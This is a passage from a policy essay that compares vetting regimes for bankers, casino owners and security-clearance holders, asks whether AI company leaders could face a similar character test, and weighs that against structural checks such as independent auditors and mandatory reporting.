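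Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which let him seek court orders as well as money. No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53's ban on false statements. There are also no official figures yet on how many employees have used the law's whistleblower protections, because the attorney general's first annual report on them isn't due until 2027.

### The White House Accord

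On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The leaders were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

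Each company promised to have internal controls on its models, a team to check them, an assessment by an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The original text had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for the controls in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by that January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

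These commitments don't examine the people who run the companies. The auditors will assess whether controls on models work, such as whether they stop a model from hacking other systems. An auditor could find that every control works without learning whether the chief executive tells regulators the truth. The audits could still provide indirect evidence of a leader's honesty, because outsiders could compare the findings with what the leader had said about the same controls. But the accord sends the reports to the board committee, and the published accounts of its text mention no duty to release them.

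The accord also doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified or independent, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's company sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the gap. The board committees may not be independent either if the leader controls the board, as Musk does at SpaceX.

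### How British regulators vet senior bankers

Britain introduced its present rules for senior bankers in 2016, after the financial crisis and an interest-rate rigging scandal. A regulator must approve candidates as fit and proper before they can take a senior management post at a bank. The test covers honesty, integrity and reputation, as well as competence and financial soundness.

The bank must first check the candidate's criminal record and collect regulatory references from their employers over the past six years. These references are much more useful than ordinary ones because a former employer that is itself a regulated financial firm must use a standard form, report disciplinary action over certain kinds of misconduct, and correct the reference if it later learns of something serious. It also must not sign an agreement that limits what it can disclose, so an exit contract of the kind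 OpenAI used could not keep such facts out of a reference.

The bank then applies to the regulator, which may interview the candidate. The regulator can approve the candidate only if it is satisfied that they are fit and proper, so the burden of proof is on the applicants. If it intends to refuse, it must give its reasons in writing and allow a reply, and the applicants can then take the case to an independent tribunal. The burden is on the regulator when it wants to punish someone for misconduct.

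Formal refusals are rare, partly because candidates in difficulty tend to withdraw, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of how well the test works. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the rules had improved individuals' behaviour, but firms have an incentive to give their supervisor a favourable answer.

The process has let unsuitable people through. Under an earlier version of the rules, regulators interviewed Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, and approved him as chairman of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013, and regulators later banned him from the industry over his personal conduct. Regulators have also accused people wrongly. They decided to ban and fine Stuart Forsyth, who had run a small Scottish insurer, for lacking integrity, but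 the tribunal found in his favour in 2021.

Later checks can reveal what regulators missed when they approved an executive, as happened with Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. Regulators approved him in 2015. In 2018 they fined him about £640,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but let him keep his job. The following year they asked Barclays about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Staley approved a reply that the two had not been close. Emails from his former employer, JPMorgan, showed that he had described Epstein as one of his most cherished friends.

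The Financial Conduct Authority banned Staley in 2023, and the tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced his fine. The regulator had caught him by comparing a written answer with records he did not control, but the ban came four years after the letter and two years after he had left the bank.

### Casino licences

American states investigate casino owners much more closely, because organised crime once ran many casinos. In Nevada, applicants hand over tax returns, bank records and a detailed personal history. State agents then trace the source of their money and question their associates, at the applicants' expense. The investigation covers major shareholders as well as executives.

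Nevada law treats a gambling licence as a privilege, and applicants must prove good character, honesty and integrity. New Jersey requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Applicants can answer concerns at a public hearing, but Nevada's courts will not review a refusal. An honest applicant with a bad reputation could therefore lose a business and have little hope of getting the mistake corrected.

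Nobody seems to have measured how often these inquiries reach the wrong conclusion, but regulators have disagreed about the same person. Nevada allowed the casino company MGM to partner with Pansy Ho in Macau. New Jersey's investigators concluded in 2009 that she was unsuitable, largely because of her father's alleged links to organised crime. At least one state must have misjudged her or set the wrong standard.

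Even an intrusive investigation can miss what a company hides, and reporters with far weaker powers may be the ones who expose it. Massachusetts found Wynn Resorts, founded by Steve Wynn, suitable for a licence in 2013. In 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported allegations of sexual misconduct against Wynn, which he denies. The state's investigators then found that executives had known of allegations and concealed them. The original inquiry had also missed a $7.5 million settlement of one accusation, which Wynn made through a separate company in 2005. The state fined Wynn Resorts $35 million but let it keep its licence.

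### Security clearances

People who need access to American government secrets fill in a long form about their past homes, jobs, finances, foreign contacts, drug use and crimes. Lying on it deliberately is a crime. Investigators check records and, for higher clearances, interview the applicant and people who know them. Automated checks then continue for as long as the person holds the clearance, an advantage over a one-time test.

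If an applicant who works for a defence contractor disputes the facts, the government has to produce evidence of those facts. The applicant then has to explain why granting the clearance would still be safe, and officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Applicants get written reasons and can reply, and contractors' employees can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, so ordinary courts rarely review the merits of a refusal.

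These checks have missed some very damaging people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. The investigators can also cut corners. In 2014, the Justice Department accused USIS, a company the government paid to do background checks, of submitting 665,000 incomplete ones. USIS later settled the case by giving up at least $30 million in payments. The auditors under the White House Accord could also be tempted to cut corners, though the companies they examine, rather than the government, will pay them.

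Screening also flags innocent people. In a 2003 report, the National Research Council considered 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, using an optimistic estimate of the polygraph's accuracy. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag 1,598 innocent people. The test is five times as likely to flag a spy as an innocent person (a likelihood ratio of 5), but spies are so rare that 99.5% of the people flagged would be innocent. If 20% of AI leaders were dishonest, 56% of those flagged by an equally accurate test would be dishonest. That might justify a closer investigation, but not taking a company away from its leader.

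Some AI leaders may already have been through this process. Musk, for example, reportedly holds a top-secret clearance because of SpaceX's government work. A clearance mainly shows that officials trust someone to keep secrets from foreign governments, not that the person tells the truth to the public or a safety regulator. Outsiders also can't read the file.

### Could AI leaders face a similar test?

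Most published proposals for licensing AI would examine companies and models. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he favoured an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body later that year, with conditions on testing, risk management and incident reporting. Neither proposal focused on chief executives' character, though a licensing agency could add a test of it.

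New York may have the easiest route to a character test for AI executives. Its Department of Financial Services already investigates the character and fitness of people who run cryptocurrency businesses, and the RAISE Act gives it broad powers to make and enforce rules for AI developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department would probably still need a new law to reject an AI executive as unfit.

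Anyone assessing the character of AI leaders would need staff who understand AI companies but don't depend on them, and few such people exist. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the later jobs of its contributors. One writer now works at Anthropic, an adviser at OpenAI, and another writer at the California office that receives companies' incident reports. An assessor may later want a job from the person being assessed, though none of these moves suggests bad faith. Barring assessors from joining the industry for several years afterwards would help, but it would also put off some of the best candidates.

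Political abuse is probably the greatest danger of a government test of character. In 1954 the US government revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been flawed. In March 2025, Trump withdrew the clearances of several political opponents, including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Three months later Trump fell out with Musk, who had spent over $250 million on the 2024 election, and publicly threatened Musk's government contracts. If presidential appointees had been judging Musk's character, their verdict might have changed within a week because of the quarrel.

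Secrecy would make abuse harder to spot. In June 2026 the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, which effectively took them off the market until the company had improved their security. In August it refused to publish its framework for testing new models, and one expert objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026). The security concerns may have been real, but unless outsiders can read the standard, they can't tell whether officials treat a critic's company the same as a friend's.

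A narrower test could cover only whether a leader had knowingly given false information to an authority, hidden records or punished someone for reporting a danger, rather than general good character. The regulator would have to state its case in writing and prove it before an independent tribunal. This would miss leaders who had never been caught, but it would give officials less room to punish people for their opinions.

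Founders who control their companies are hard to remove, but gambling regulators have managed it. Steve Wynn resigned and sold his shares within two months of the first press report of allegations against him, and his company kept operating. When New Jersey objected to MGM's business partner, MGM put its half of an Atlantic City casino into a trust to keep the partnership. A government could similarly require a founder who failed a character test to hand his votes to an independent trustee, but let him keep the shares' financial value. Britain already requires approval for anyone who wants 10% of a bank's shares or votes.

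Replacing the founder of an AI company could still do harm. Key researchers might leave, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023, and the successor might be no more honest. Regulators who expect such disruption may hesitate to act, so they would do better to set conditions before a company depends on one person.

A test would have even less force abroad. California can't remove Liang Wenfeng from DeepSeek, and a Chinese regulator would have its own idea of a suitable leader. A government can refuse to let a foreign company sell services in its market, but anyone can download a model that the company has released openly. A government could also press domestic companies to avoid unsuitable partners, as New Jersey did with MGM. If only American leaders faced a demanding test, they would complain that it helped their Chinese rivals. Countries could reduce that problem by recognising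 each other's findings, but they would first have to trust each other's regulators.

### Limiting power instead of judging character

The philosopher David Hume described a maxim that people who design a government should assume every man is a knave. By the same reasoning, outsiders should rely on rules that would work even if an AI company's leader were dishonest. Every test of character is sometimes wrong, and a person who passes may change or hand power to someone worse. A rule against releasing dangerous models would still apply in each of these cases.

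But somebody has to find out whether the model is dangerous. *Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 relies on companies to disclose the evidence behind their safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives government bodies power to check it. If a dishonest leader hides a failed test, officials may not know there is anything to check. The leader may also choose the auditor, decide whether a model has reached the company's own danger threshold, or lobby to weaken the rule. Most existing constraints on AI companies therefore depend partly on candour.

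Tax collection suggests a way to reduce that dependence. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans fail to report about 1% of income from wages, where employers withhold tax and send the figures to the government. For income that nobody else reports, such as much of what the self-employed earn, the figure is about 55%. Employers' reports give wage earners less chance to hide income, which explains the gap better than a difference in honesty would.

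To learn about AI companies, governments could require cloud providers to report large training runs and have an auditor chosen by the regulator read test logs directly, instead of a summary that managers had approved. Protected whistleblowers could also provide information. Each source has limits. For example, a company that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report on it, and an auditor may not know which logs are missing.

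Suppose that 20% of leaders are dishonest, that they hide 60% of dangerous test results, and that auditors miss half of what they hide. Honest leaders hide nothing. The share of dangerous results that stays hidden from everyone is then

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.06

or 6%. Vetting that halved the share of dishonest leaders would reduce this to 3%, and so would better auditing that missed only a quarter of what they hid. Doing both would reduce it to 1.5%. With these invented figures, judging character and limiting power are equally useful, but auditing has an advantage in practice. It doesn't require anyone to decide who is honest, and it may also catch the mistakes of leaders who are.

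A constraint also has to hold when the leader tries to remove it. If the chief executive can replace an auditor, the auditor may have no more power over him than OpenAI's board had over Altman in 2023. Listed companies in America must have an audit committee of independent directors to hire their financial auditor. They must also publicly report any change of auditor and certain disagreements that preceded it. The White House Accord could copy both rules without anyone having to judge a leader's character.
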